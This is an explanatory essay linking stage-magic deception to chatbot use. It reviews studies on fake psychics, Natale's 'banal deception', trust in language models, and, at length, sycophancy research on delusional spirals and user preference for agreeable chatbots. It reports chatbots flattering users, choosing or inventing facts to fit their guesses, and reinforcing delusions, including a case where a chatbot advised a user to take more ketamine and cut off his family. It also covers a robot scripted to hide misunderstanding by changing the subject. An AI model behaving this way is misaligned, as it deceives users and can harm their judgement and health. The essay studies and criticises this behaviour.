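*Occult belief* (Benassi, Singer and Reynolds, 1980) reports the best-known experiments. Craig Reynolds, a student who could do stage magic, put on a choir robe and performed for university classes in California. He read written messages while blindfolded and bent a metal bar by stroking it. Before he came in, the teacher suggested to some classes that he had psychic powers and told others he would only do tricks. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cherished beliefs*, 58 to 77 per cent of students in class after class said they were convinced he was psychic, and explanations changed few minds.

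That range covers classes with different introductions, so it does not show whether the warning helped. Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) report in *Magic Performances* that students told Reynolds was a psychic were more inclined to give his tricks a psychic explanation, but more than half of those told he was a conjuror also considered one.

Lesaffre and colleagues ran three similar studies with 261 psychology students in London. In two of them, the performer claimed to contact a dead relative of a woman in the audience, who was secretly working with him. He also made deliberate mistakes in a guessing trick to seem more genuine. Students read either that he was a professional psychic or that he was a professional magician, but the description did not significantly affect how they explained the performance. Ninety-six of them (37 per cent) agreed both that he had used psychic powers and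 that he had used ordinary trickery.

This makes the students look more gullible than they probably were. Before they read the description, the experimenter told all of them that the performer had passed most of a set of tests for psychic ability. Those who then read that he was a magician had received conflicting statements from the same researchers. An earlier study by Christine Mohr and colleagues, which used a single trick, found that the description did matter.

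Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2020), in *Talking to the dead in the classroom*, staged a similar performance in Switzerland but left unclear what the performer was. About 65 per cent of students favoured a psychic explanation, and only 2 per cent accepted both explanations. The mixed answers in London may therefore partly reflect the mixed messages, though the performances differed in other ways too. The 65 per cent figure does not measure belief after disclosure, because nobody had told these students that they were watching a magician.

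In *Experiencing misinformation*, Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues (2022) distinguished knowing that something is a trick from knowing how it works. They staged another conversation with the dead for 225 prospective students, after the same false introduction about psychic tests. One group received no warning. A second read that the performer was a magician with no psychic ability. A third also read that he would use an accomplice, general statements that fit everyone, and an electronic die.

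On a scale from 1 to 7, people who knew the performer's methods agreed with a psychic explanation about 1.2 points less than people given no warning. Those who knew only that he was a magician agreed about half a point less, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two warnings just missed statistical significance (p = .08), so knowing the methods probably helps more, but this is not certain. Both warnings made people about one point more willing to explain the performance as trickery. People told only that he was a magician had therefore evidently understood the warning, but many still did not rule out psychic powers.

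Kuhn and colleagues also measured general belief in psychic abilities before and after the performance. It rose by about 0.3 points among people who received no warning and by about 0.2 points among those who knew only that the performer was a magician. It did not change significantly among those who knew the methods. The researchers state in their abstract that the performance increased belief even in people who had been warned, but the 0.2-point increase was only marginally significant (p = .054).

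Calling the performer a magician may not be enough to dispel belief in his psychic powers, partly because the label does not explain how he knew about the woman's father. A spectator who cannot think of a method may keep the psychic explanation for lack of a better one. Learning that the woman was an accomplice explains how he knew. Hints about the real method likewise helped people who were stuck on a false solution to a card trick.

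In a second experiment, Kuhn and colleagues explained the methods to 125 students after the performance. The students' psychic beliefs fell immediately and were still lower a week later among the 78 who answered again. This result is more encouraging than the newspaper's account of Reynolds's classes. But every student heard the explanation, and the researchers did not measure beliefs before the performance, so the fall may partly have been a reversal of an increase the performance had just caused.

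A true label can also fail to correct a false belief, because the two are compatible. *Fake science* (Lan, Mohr and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a magician claimed to read a volunteer's thoughts using psychological skills. Afterwards, students believed more strongly that people can read minds from tiny facial expressions and muscle movements. It made no difference whether the researchers had introduced him as a magician or a psychologist. Their belief is less strange than a belief in psychic powers, because a magician could well know some psychology. Similarly, a user can know that a chatbot is a program and still believe that it remembers them or wants them to be happy.

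### Being polite to a machine

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was alarmed at how quickly people became emotionally involved. But her request for privacy is weak evidence that she took the program for a person. People also want to keep their diaries private, and Jess Love, who interviewed Jay, compares talking to a chatbot to having a diary that writes back.

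In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* that people apply social rules to computers and other media. In a later experiment by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if they were sparing its feelings. *Would you be impressed* cites a 2019 survey in which 54 per cent of smart speaker owners reported saying "please" to the device.

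A common explanation for why people treat machines socially is that they do it mindlessly. A voice or a question triggers a social habit before they think about who or what is speaking. The media scholar Simone Natale objects that people also do it on purpose. They ask Alexa whether it is human, and they wish it goodnight knowing that it does not sleep as they do. *Deceitful Media* (Natale, 2021) proposes the idea of banal deception to cover both kinds of behaviour.

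### Banal deception

Natale begins with Google Duplex, a program that telephones businesses to make bookings. In a recording Google presented in 2018, the program hesitated like a person, and a hair salon's employee took the booking believing she was talking to one. Some commentators suspected that Google had doctored the recording. If it was genuine, the employee was deceived in the usual sense, because she had a false belief about who was calling. Natale is more interested in voice assistants such as Siri, whose users know they are talking to a machine.

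*Banal deception* is his term for everyday illusions that are built into a technology and that users take for granted and find useful. He lists five characteristics of it.

| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The technology seems like a normal part of daily life | Siri users wondered whether it made them lazy, not what it meant to be human |
| Functional | The illusion has some value to the user | Treating an assistant socially makes it easier to use at home |
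| Oblivious | The user does not think of the exchange as deception | Someone says goodnight to Alexa without asking what the words imply |
| Low definition | The technology leaves gaps for the user's imagination | Different users imagine different characters behind the same voice |
| Programmed | Designers create the effect using what they know about people | A companion chatbot has a personality designed to awaken empathy |

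*Adapted from Natale.*

The third characteristic is the clearest difference from a magic show. Spectators think about the deception constantly, and many spend the evening trying to work out how it's done. Siri's users also know that they're dealing with something artificial, but they have no reason to keep thinking about it.

The fourth is closest to the audience contribution because a voice without a face leaves the user to imagine the rest of the character, much as Anna supplied the events that made a reader's vague sentences fit her. Natale thinks this is why voice assistants have become more influential than humanoid robots, which leave users less to imagine. Price seems a simpler explanation, since putting an assistant on a phone costs far less than building a robot.

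Natale does not regard these users as naive. He argues that people exploit their own capacity for illusion, as they do in the cinema when they enjoy seeing a series of still pictures as movement. Users likewise let themselves respond to a voice as if it belonged to someone because this makes the device more pleasant and useful. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) extends the idea to digital media in general, including the MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people would not hear.

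Natale himself raises the obvious objection that this makes deception the same as ordinary perception. He replies that deception ranges from fraud to effects that nobody thinks of as deceptive, and that studying the subtle cases helps explain the blatant ones. He borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Wrathall, in which a walker in the woods mistakes a bush for a deer. The ability to find patterns that misleads the walker would help them notice a real danger on another day.

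The example shows that illusions and accurate perception can have the same cause, but not that both are deception. The walker believes something false about the bush. Someone listening to an MP3 need not believe anything false about the music, and a filmgoer who sees movement knows that the screen is flat. It seems more useful to ask separately whether a technology creates an impression and whether the user comes to believe something false because of it. Natale prefers "deception" to "illusion" because the word draws attention to the designers who intend the effect. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from the designers' aims what the user believes.

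In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues also extend the term "banal deception" to false, outdated or oversimplified answers from ChatGPT. An answer with the wrong date has no value to the user, so it lacks the second of Natale's characteristics. Using the same term for a pleasant voice and a factual error does little to explain either.

Natale is more persuasive when he argues that whether an effect is acceptable depends on its consequences, not on whether we call it deception. A companion chatbot that arouses affection may be harmless until the company that owns it uses that affection to influence how people vote. Users who accepted the affection may not have agreed to this use of it.

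### Belief or make-believe?

A simpler view is that users play along with a fiction. In *Would you be impressed*, Sarah Rose Siskind, Eric Nichols and Randy Gomez compare a chatbot user's state of mind with that of a magic audience. On this account, conversation with a machine requires suspending disbelief, which makes it more like fantasy than deception.

The philosopher Kendall Walton gave a well-known example of this kind of make-believe. A man called Charles trembles in the cinema as a green slime comes towards him on the screen. He does not run away or warn anyone, because he does not really believe in the slime. His fear is part of a game in which the slime is real.

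The same reasoning suggests a test for chatbot users. Suppose a companion chatbot runs only when it receives a message, and greets people with "I've been thinking about you all day." Researchers could offer users money for correctly saying whether the program had done anything between messages. Someone who was playing along would say no to earn the money. If 60 of 100 users told the chatbot they were touched, but only 10 told the researchers it had been active, most of the 60 were probably pretending or being polite.

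Willingness to make a sacrifice for a chatbot doesn't show that a person has been deceived, because someone might run back into a burning house for an old teddy bear without believing that it feels pain. Strong attachment doesn't show it by itself either. Natale cites research in which users of the companion chatbot Replika became strongly attached to it while well aware that it was software. Their attachment can be real even if they believe nothing false about what Replika is.

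The studies of fake psychics have a similar weakness, since ticking a number on a questionnaire has no consequences. A student may put a 5 for psychic powers because the performance was moving and a 5 for trickery because that is the sensible answer. Jay's spectators come closer to acting on a belief when they ask him whether to take a job in Phoenix, though moving there on his advice would be much better evidence that they believed him.

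People can also agree to a general pretence without knowing about particular deceptions within it. Siskind and colleagues drew up ten principles from informal interviews with magicians and used them to write a conversation for Haru, a small social robot. The principles include giving a trick a story, preparing several possible endings and finishing with a surprise. In one exchange, Haru asks what the person fears most, though the writers might have prepared replies to only four common fears. If someone names another, Haru calls it scary and asks whether they know the technical term for a fear of confined spaces. The question moves the conversation to a prepared topic and hides the fact that Haru had no specific reply to the person's answer.

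Evaluators preferred this conversation to one written without the principles. They thought it had more emotional connection and that Haru was more energetic, funny and interesting. On questions about the individual principles, five of nine showed a significant improvement. However, the evaluators were judging another person's conversation, so the results may not reflect how it feels to talk to Haru directly.

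The design was meant to be fun, and changing the subject to claustrophobia is unlikely to harm anyone. But the comparison with a magic show is weaker than it looks, because a magic audience has agreed that the performer may hide how things work. Someone who tells a robot their worst fear knows that it is a robot, but may reasonably assume that it is responding to what they said. If a chatbot for people with anxiety used the same misdirection, its users could believe it had understood them when it had only changed the subject.

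### Attributing a mind, and trusting it

If people trusted chatbots because they imagined a conscious being behind the words, those who attributed more consciousness to a chatbot would follow its advice more often. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 people. Participants first rated how capable a language model was of consciousness and other mental states, then made decisions that they could revise after receiving advice from a language model.

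The results were strong evidence against the expected link. People who attributed more experience to the model, including emotions and consciousness, tended to take less of its advice, while those who attributed more intelligence to it, such as reasoning and planning, tended to take more. People seem to distinguish between a machine seeming able to feel and seeming competent, and to want advice from machines they consider competent.

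This correlation doesn't show that persuading someone that a chatbot has feelings would make them trust it less. People who know little about AI might both attribute feelings to it and be wary of its advice. The result may also depend on the kind of advice. A user deciding whether to leave a partner might value apparent empathy more than someone choosing an answer in an experiment, and in the study of mental health chatbots, people trusted the program more when they heard that it cared. But Colombatto and colleagues' experiment makes it doubtful that imagining a conscious mind is the main reason people rely on chatbots for ordinary decisions.

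People who attribute experience to an AI may not be mistaken. Colombatto and colleagues note that users' views often diverge from expert opinion, but experts disagree about what consciousness requires. Some hold that the right kind of information processing would be enough, whatever carries it out, while others hold that consciousness depends on a living body. Calling every such attribution an illusion assumes an answer to this unresolved question.

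A belief can be unjustified without being false. A chatbot that has learned from text written by people can produce "I missed you" whether or not it feels anything. If it is equally likely to produce the sentence either way, a user who gave it a 5 per cent chance of having feelings should still give it 5 per cent after reading the words. It is easier to check whether a chatbot has kept a record of last week's conversation, because that depends on how the software works. A user who is wrong about this holds a false belief.

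### After the machine has been wrong

People may keep using a chatbot after they notice that it has misled them. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received misleading answers. About 54 per cent reported oversimplification, and 40 per cent reported factual errors. Afterwards, 54.1 per cent kept using ChatGPT as before, 38.6 per cent used it less and 7.3 per cent stopped. Only 8.6 per cent said they always checked its answers.

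These figures don't measure how often users are deceived, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Users who kept using ChatGPT after noticing an error weren't necessarily fooled again, just as someone who gets a bad recipe from a cookbook may sensibly keep the book for its other recipes. In follow-up interviews with 12 of the users in early 2024, people described becoming more cautious, but some came to trust ChatGPT more as they discovered what it was good for.

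Users who sometimes verified ChatGPT's answers tended to keep using it, whereas those who verified every answer tended to use it less. Checking everything may use up the time the chatbot was supposed to save, or the most distrustful users may both check more and leave sooner. Either way, the people who continue are likely to check only some answers, and they have to decide which ones without knowing where the errors are.

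### What a reminder can change

A notice saying "this is an AI" is most useful to someone who does not already know. The salon employee in the Duplex recording presumably thought a program would almost never ring to book a haircut, so a disclosure at the start of the call would have completely changed her mind about what was calling. A user who is already 99 per cent sure that Replika is software can become at most one percentage point more certain, though the notice may still prompt them to think about what they know.

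Experiments on persuasion suggest that labels and warnings about AI often have little effect. Gallegos and colleagues' labels on policy messages made little difference to how far people changed their minds, and neither did warnings about a biased writing assistant.

None of these experiments tested repeated reminders in a long relationship with a companion chatbot, where their effect might be larger or unwelcome. A lonely person who already knows that nobody is there may find it painful to hear it again. But people can also forget what they know. Lesaffre and colleagues mention studies in which researchers told participants from the start that a brain scanner was fake, yet a week later many seemed to have forgotten. The researchers observed this but did not measure it. Still, it is a reason to test reminders at intervals instead of relying on a single notice.

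Jess Love worries that knowing we are talking to a machine will never be enough, because we want to believe the illusion. The experiments with fake psychics give more reason for hope. Knowing the performer's profession had a small and uncertain effect, but knowing his methods helped. The equivalent for a chatbot would be information about the particular impression a user is likely to form. The program could say, for example, "I have no record of our earlier conversations" or "I would probably have encouraged the opposite plan too." Researchers could repeat the three-group design, giving some users no notice, some a general notice and some a specific one, and ask them what the chatbot remembers or how much weight its encouragement deserves.

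### When is the trick over?

KQED introduces the interview by noting that with chatbots, unlike at a magic show, it is "not always clear when the trick is over." Jay raises a slightly different concern, that some people never had the chance to agree to the deception. This is a good objection to a program that passes as a person on the telephone, but it applies much less to someone who deliberately opens a companion app.

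The point about endings is harder to dismiss, although the deception in a magic show does not always end with the performance. Jay's spectators still believe in his powers after they leave the theatre, and most of Kuhn and colleagues' students were astonished when the performer finally explained what he had done. A show does at least set limits on the pretence, because everything on stage is part of the act. Few people would rely on a magician's statements for practical decisions such as planning a train journey.

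A chatbot mixes pretence with useful information. It may correctly tell someone that the last train leaves at 23:10, then say in the same window and the same friendly tone that it can't wait to hear about the trip. The user can check the train time at the station. Finding it correct is a good reason to trust the chatbot about trains, but it is not evidence that anything was looking forward to hearing about the trip.

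## How can a user's own guess come back as evidence for it?

For many questions, people have only the chatbot's answer to go on. Suppose someone who is 50 per cent sure that the lights in their office are to blame for their headaches writes, "I think the new lights at work are giving me headaches. Could that be right?" The chatbot replies that this is quite plausible and explains how flickering light can strain the eyes. If the user considers such a reply four times as likely when the lights are the cause as when they aren't, they will now be 80 per cent sure. But a sycophantic chatbot might have been just as encouraging if the user had suspected coffee or a bad pillow. If it would have supported the guess whether or not the guess was right, the reply is no evidence for it, and the user should still be 50 per cent sure.

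A user states a guess, the chatbot answers in its favour, and the user counts the answer as independent evidence. The user will probably sound surer in the next message, which gives the chatbot a stronger opinion to agree with. The people who discussed the bent key made a similar mistake when they gave full weight to a second account that merely copied the first, though with a chatbot both accounts come from the user.

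### Testing a guess where it should work

People can get stuck on a wrong guess without a chatbot's help. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. To discover it, they made up other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the numbers increased.

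Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two". They tried sets like 8-10-12 and were told each time that the set followed the rule. Only six got the rule right at their first announcement. Those six had tried eight sets on average, while those who got it wrong had tried fewer than four. Even after Wason rejected a rule, more than half of the next sets people tried still fitted it.

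Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this *positive testing*, which means examining cases where one expects the guess to hold. They argue that it differs from a bias towards confirmation because a positive test can prove a guess wrong, depending on how the guess is related to the truth. The table shows what happens to someone who guesses "goes up by two".

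| True rule | Can a set that fits the guess expose the error? | Can a set that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | No, every set that goes up by two is also increasing | Yes, 2-4-7 follows the rule |
| Any three even numbers | Yes, 1-3-5 breaks the rule | Yes, 4-6-2 follows the rule |
| Consecutive even numbers, going up | Yes, 1-3-5 breaks the rule | No, every such set breaks the rule too |

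*Adapted from Klayman and Ha.*

Wason deliberately chose a rule for which positive tests would fail. Such tests are often sensible in everyday life. Someone who suspects that strawberries give them a rash will learn more by eating a strawberry than by trying one of the hundreds of foods they don't suspect.

A positive test is useful only if the person would find out if it failed. Wason's students could rely on him to say no when a set of numbers broke the rule, but a user who tests an idea on a sycophantic chatbot may get a yes even if the idea is wrong.

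### Examples chosen to fit

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths work out what should happen to a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know that the chatbot is choosing examples to fit the user's guess. The user has seen initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user then picks one hypothesis, h\*, in proportion to these probabilities and tells the chatbot.

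An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and replies with an example of how the world really works. After many such examples, the user settles on the true hypothesis, or on the nearest one they have thought of. A sycophantic chatbot instead replies with an example, d₁, of the kind one would expect if h\* were true. The user applies Bayes' rule as usual:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

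The sum covers every hypothesis h′ that the user considers. To find the average result, we multiply this by how often each example turns up. The example depends on the guess, and the guess depends on the user's beliefs, so d₁ turns up with probability Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀). That is the same sum as the one below the division sign, so the two cancel. Adding up over all possible examples leaves:

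average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step works because the probabilities of all the possible examples add up to 1. On average, then, the conversation leaves belief in every hypothesis unchanged, and this calculation doesn't depend on how the world really works.

A sycophantic chatbot makes each user more certain without changing the users' average belief. Suppose 100 users are choosing between two rules, and each gives the wrong rule a 60 per cent probability. After enough examples from the chatbot, about 60 will be certain of the wrong rule and about 40 of the right one, so the average probability they give the wrong rule is still 60 per cent. With an unbiased chatbot, nearly all 100 would find the right rule.

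Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by giving 557 people a version of Wason's task in which the rule was "three even numbers". Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sets that followed the rule, one at a time, and they revised their guess and rating after each.

| How the chatbot chose its sets | Example if the guess was "goes up by two" | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
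|---|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | Up to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To conflict with the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random sets of even numbers | Any three even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

*Results from A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI.*

People using the default chatbot did about as badly at finding the rule as people using the one instructed to fit their guess. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find it. Most of them still failed, but they were no longer confident in a wrong answer.

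A single example that fits a guess can be so convincing because it would be strong evidence if the chatbot had picked it at random. Suppose each set is three even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats allowed. There are 1,000 such sets, and eight of them go up in steps of two. If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that follow the rule, it will give 8-10-12 one time in eight if the rule is "even numbers going up by two", but only one time in 1,000 if the rule is "any even numbers". The likelihood ratio is 125. But if the chatbot picks a set to fit the guess, it is equally likely to give 8-10-12 under either rule, so the ratio is 1 and the example doesn't favor either rule.

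Participants could not propose their own sets. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might have tried 1-3-5 and discovered the mistake, but the chatbot never offered a set that broke the rule. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a biased source better than the effect of people's own testing habits.

About 16 per cent of the people who saw random examples gave no final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw fitting examples. The higher dropout rate cannot explain much of the difference. Even if everyone who dropped out had reacted like the people with the default chatbot, the average change would still have been about −47 points.

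It is less clear that deliberately contradicting people helps them find the rule. The difference between fitting and conflicting sets (8.4 and 14.1 per cent) could be due to chance. Conflicting sets may also have ruled out too little, since 2-8-14 still fits "goes up in equal steps", whereas a random set in no particular order rules out several wrong guesses at once. The task also took about five minutes and had no stakes. When people discuss beliefs they have held for years, they may be harder to persuade, or chatbots may be more likely to avoid giving offence, as Batista and Griffiths point out.

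### Twelve more messages for than against

In early 2025 an accountant called Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) begins with his case. It also cites almost 300 cases, documented by a support organisation called the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. The paper examines whether sycophancy could do this to someone who reasons perfectly.

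Their model reduces the conversation to one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model the true answer is "safe", and the user starts by giving it a 50 per cent chance of being right. Every round has four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, at random but in proportion to belief. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 per cent of the time.
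2. The chatbot receives two new facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

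The chatbot agrees with the user's latest message rather than promoting a particular claim, so any lasting false belief comes from the feedback loop between the user and the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

The following calculation of how many messages this takes uses their numbers but is not theirs. A fact pointing to the false claim is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (3/5 ÷ 2/5). Each message reporting such a fact therefore needs to be only weak evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.5, and each message for the truth divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, 11 more messages for the false claim than against it give odds of about 86 to 1, or a probability of 98.9 per cent. A twelfth raises the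 odds to about 130 to 1, or 99.2 per cent.

With an impartial chatbot, the simulated user almost never reached this point. It happened significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when every reply was. In that last case, the user learns nothing about vaccines, and the side they end up on depends largely on the opinion they happened to voice first. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts without regard to the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but always fewer than the sycophantic one did, so invented facts explain only part of the problem.

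### A chatbot that reports only true facts

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. In the next simulation, it could report only true facts, but it could still choose which of the two to mention.

The same parameters show how this can mislead someone. (This calculation, too, is not in the paper.) Take a chatbot that always picks the fact that pleases. If the user voices the false claim, the chatbot can support it unless both facts point to the truth, so it does so with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the user voices the truth, the chatbot reports a fact for the false claim only when it has nothing else, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. For a user whose belief in the false claim is q, the chance that the next message supports it is:

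0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

At 50 per cent belief, this gives a 0.40 chance that a message points the wrong way, the same as for an impartial chatbot, so the user at first tends to drift towards the truth. But the chance rises with belief. Once q is above about 0.71, more than half of the messages point the wrong way, and true statements tend to push the user further into error.

Three more misleading messages than accurate ones are enough to raise someone's confidence in the false claim from 50 to 77 per cent. If the conversation could go on indefinitely, a user at 77 per cent would have about a 57 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of the false claim before becoming 99 per cent sure of the truth, compared with about 3 per cent with an impartial chatbot. A user who starts at 50 per cent would have about a 15 per cent chance, compared with less than 1 per cent with an impartial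 chatbot.

The simulations are consistent with this. Truthful chatbots misled fewer users than chatbots that invented facts, but the number still rose with sycophancy. The user's mistake is to treat selected facts as if the chatbot had drawn them at random. Someone who knew that the chatbot always picked the pleasing fact should multiply the odds that their guess was right by only about 1.3, not 1.5, when the fact supported it. They should divide the odds by 2.25 when the fact went against their guess, because the chatbot would present such a fact only if both facts were against it.

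### A user who knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. These users began by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then estimated the level from the replies while also forming a view about vaccines. They were misled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels the risk fell, because such regular agreement is easy to notice. Users who noticed it mostly stayed near 50 per cent in their belief about vaccines, so they learned little but avoided the error.

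Combining the two remedies gave an odd result, because informed users were more easily misled by a chatbot that told only the truth than by one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that careful selection of facts is harder to detect than invention.

They compare this to Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor chooses a method of investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this but still convicts all 60, because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Without the investigation, the judge would have convicted nobody. A persuader can therefore change what someone does even when that person understands the method.

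The judge has no false belief, though, since half of the 60 really are guilty. This matters for the claim in the paper's title that even ideal reasoners are at risk. The uninformed user reasons perfectly, but from a false assumption about the chatbot. The informed user starts from correct assumptions, and so is wrong only about one time in a hundred when 99 per cent sure. An informed user who starts at 50 per cent can therefore become 99 per cent sure of a false claim in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. In this model, understanding the source removes most of the danger, although Chandra and colleagues are right that a tiny percentage of a billion users is still a lot of people.

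Real people may know about sycophancy without working out how far to discount a compliment. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. But real users can also ask a friend or read a newspaper, while the simulated users only have the chatbot. The model is good evidence that the loop can mislead a careful person, but we can't use it to estimate how often it does.

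*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's own biases and love of flattery, and describes a user who can settle into either of two opposing beliefs, one of them delusional. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that accounts like these focus too much on beliefs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that people in such cases may also withdraw from friends and spend far too much time with the chatbot, which their model leaves out.

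### What harmed users' conversations contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 chat messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it for them. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project's support group, and journalists referred some of the others. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched the majority label from human raters 78 per cent of the time.

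More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy, according to the paper's text, though the figure is more than 70 per cent in a chart that averages across participants. These markers are broad and include summarising what the user has just said, which happened in 36 per cent of the messages and can be a sign of good listening. More worryingly, 37.5 per cent of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot called a user's thought "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP."

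Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots rephrase a user's idea, extend it, and tell the user that it was unique and had enormous implications. The user's guess therefore came back expanded, with praise that looked like a second opinion. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. The logs also can't show that sycophancy caused the harm, because there is no comparison group. If chatbots are just as sycophantic with people who talk to them for months and come to no harm, then finding sycophancy in these logs is no evidence that it caused the harm. Someone who is becoming delusional for other reasons may also spend more time with a chatbot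 and give it more strange ideas to agree with.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to study who influenced whom. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. They found that users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users.

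The largest accumulated effect, however, was that of chatbots on themselves. On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. This complicates the idea that users mainly hear their own guesses repeated, because even though a user may start the delusion, the chatbot eventually repeats itself too. The simulated chatbots could not repeat themselves in this way because they responded only to the latest opinion.

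Mehta and colleagues caution that the order of events doesn't prove cause. A sleepless week could make someone write a long run of delusional messages, many of which would follow a chatbot's reply without being caused by it. An experiment could settle the question, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

### Preferring the chatbot that agrees

Many users seem to like a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done.

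After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people considered themselves more in the right, by about one point on a scale from 1 to 7, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", apparently mistaking agreement for an independent judgement. In another of the experiments, people who considered the adviser more objective were also more influenced by it.

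Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results may therefore reflect participants' dislike of criticism more than their enjoyment of flattery. Nobody had heard the other person's side, so some of the participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. They also preferred these chatbots. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers on people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic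 AI".

In a later experiment, reported in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

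The most recent study suggests that people don't want unlimited flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with two more sycophantic versions and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. About 400 people each used one version, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

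The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark, compared with 55 per cent for the objective version and 90 per cent for the most sycophantic. Perhaps people notice when a chatbot is less agreeable than they are used to, but gain little from any extra agreement.

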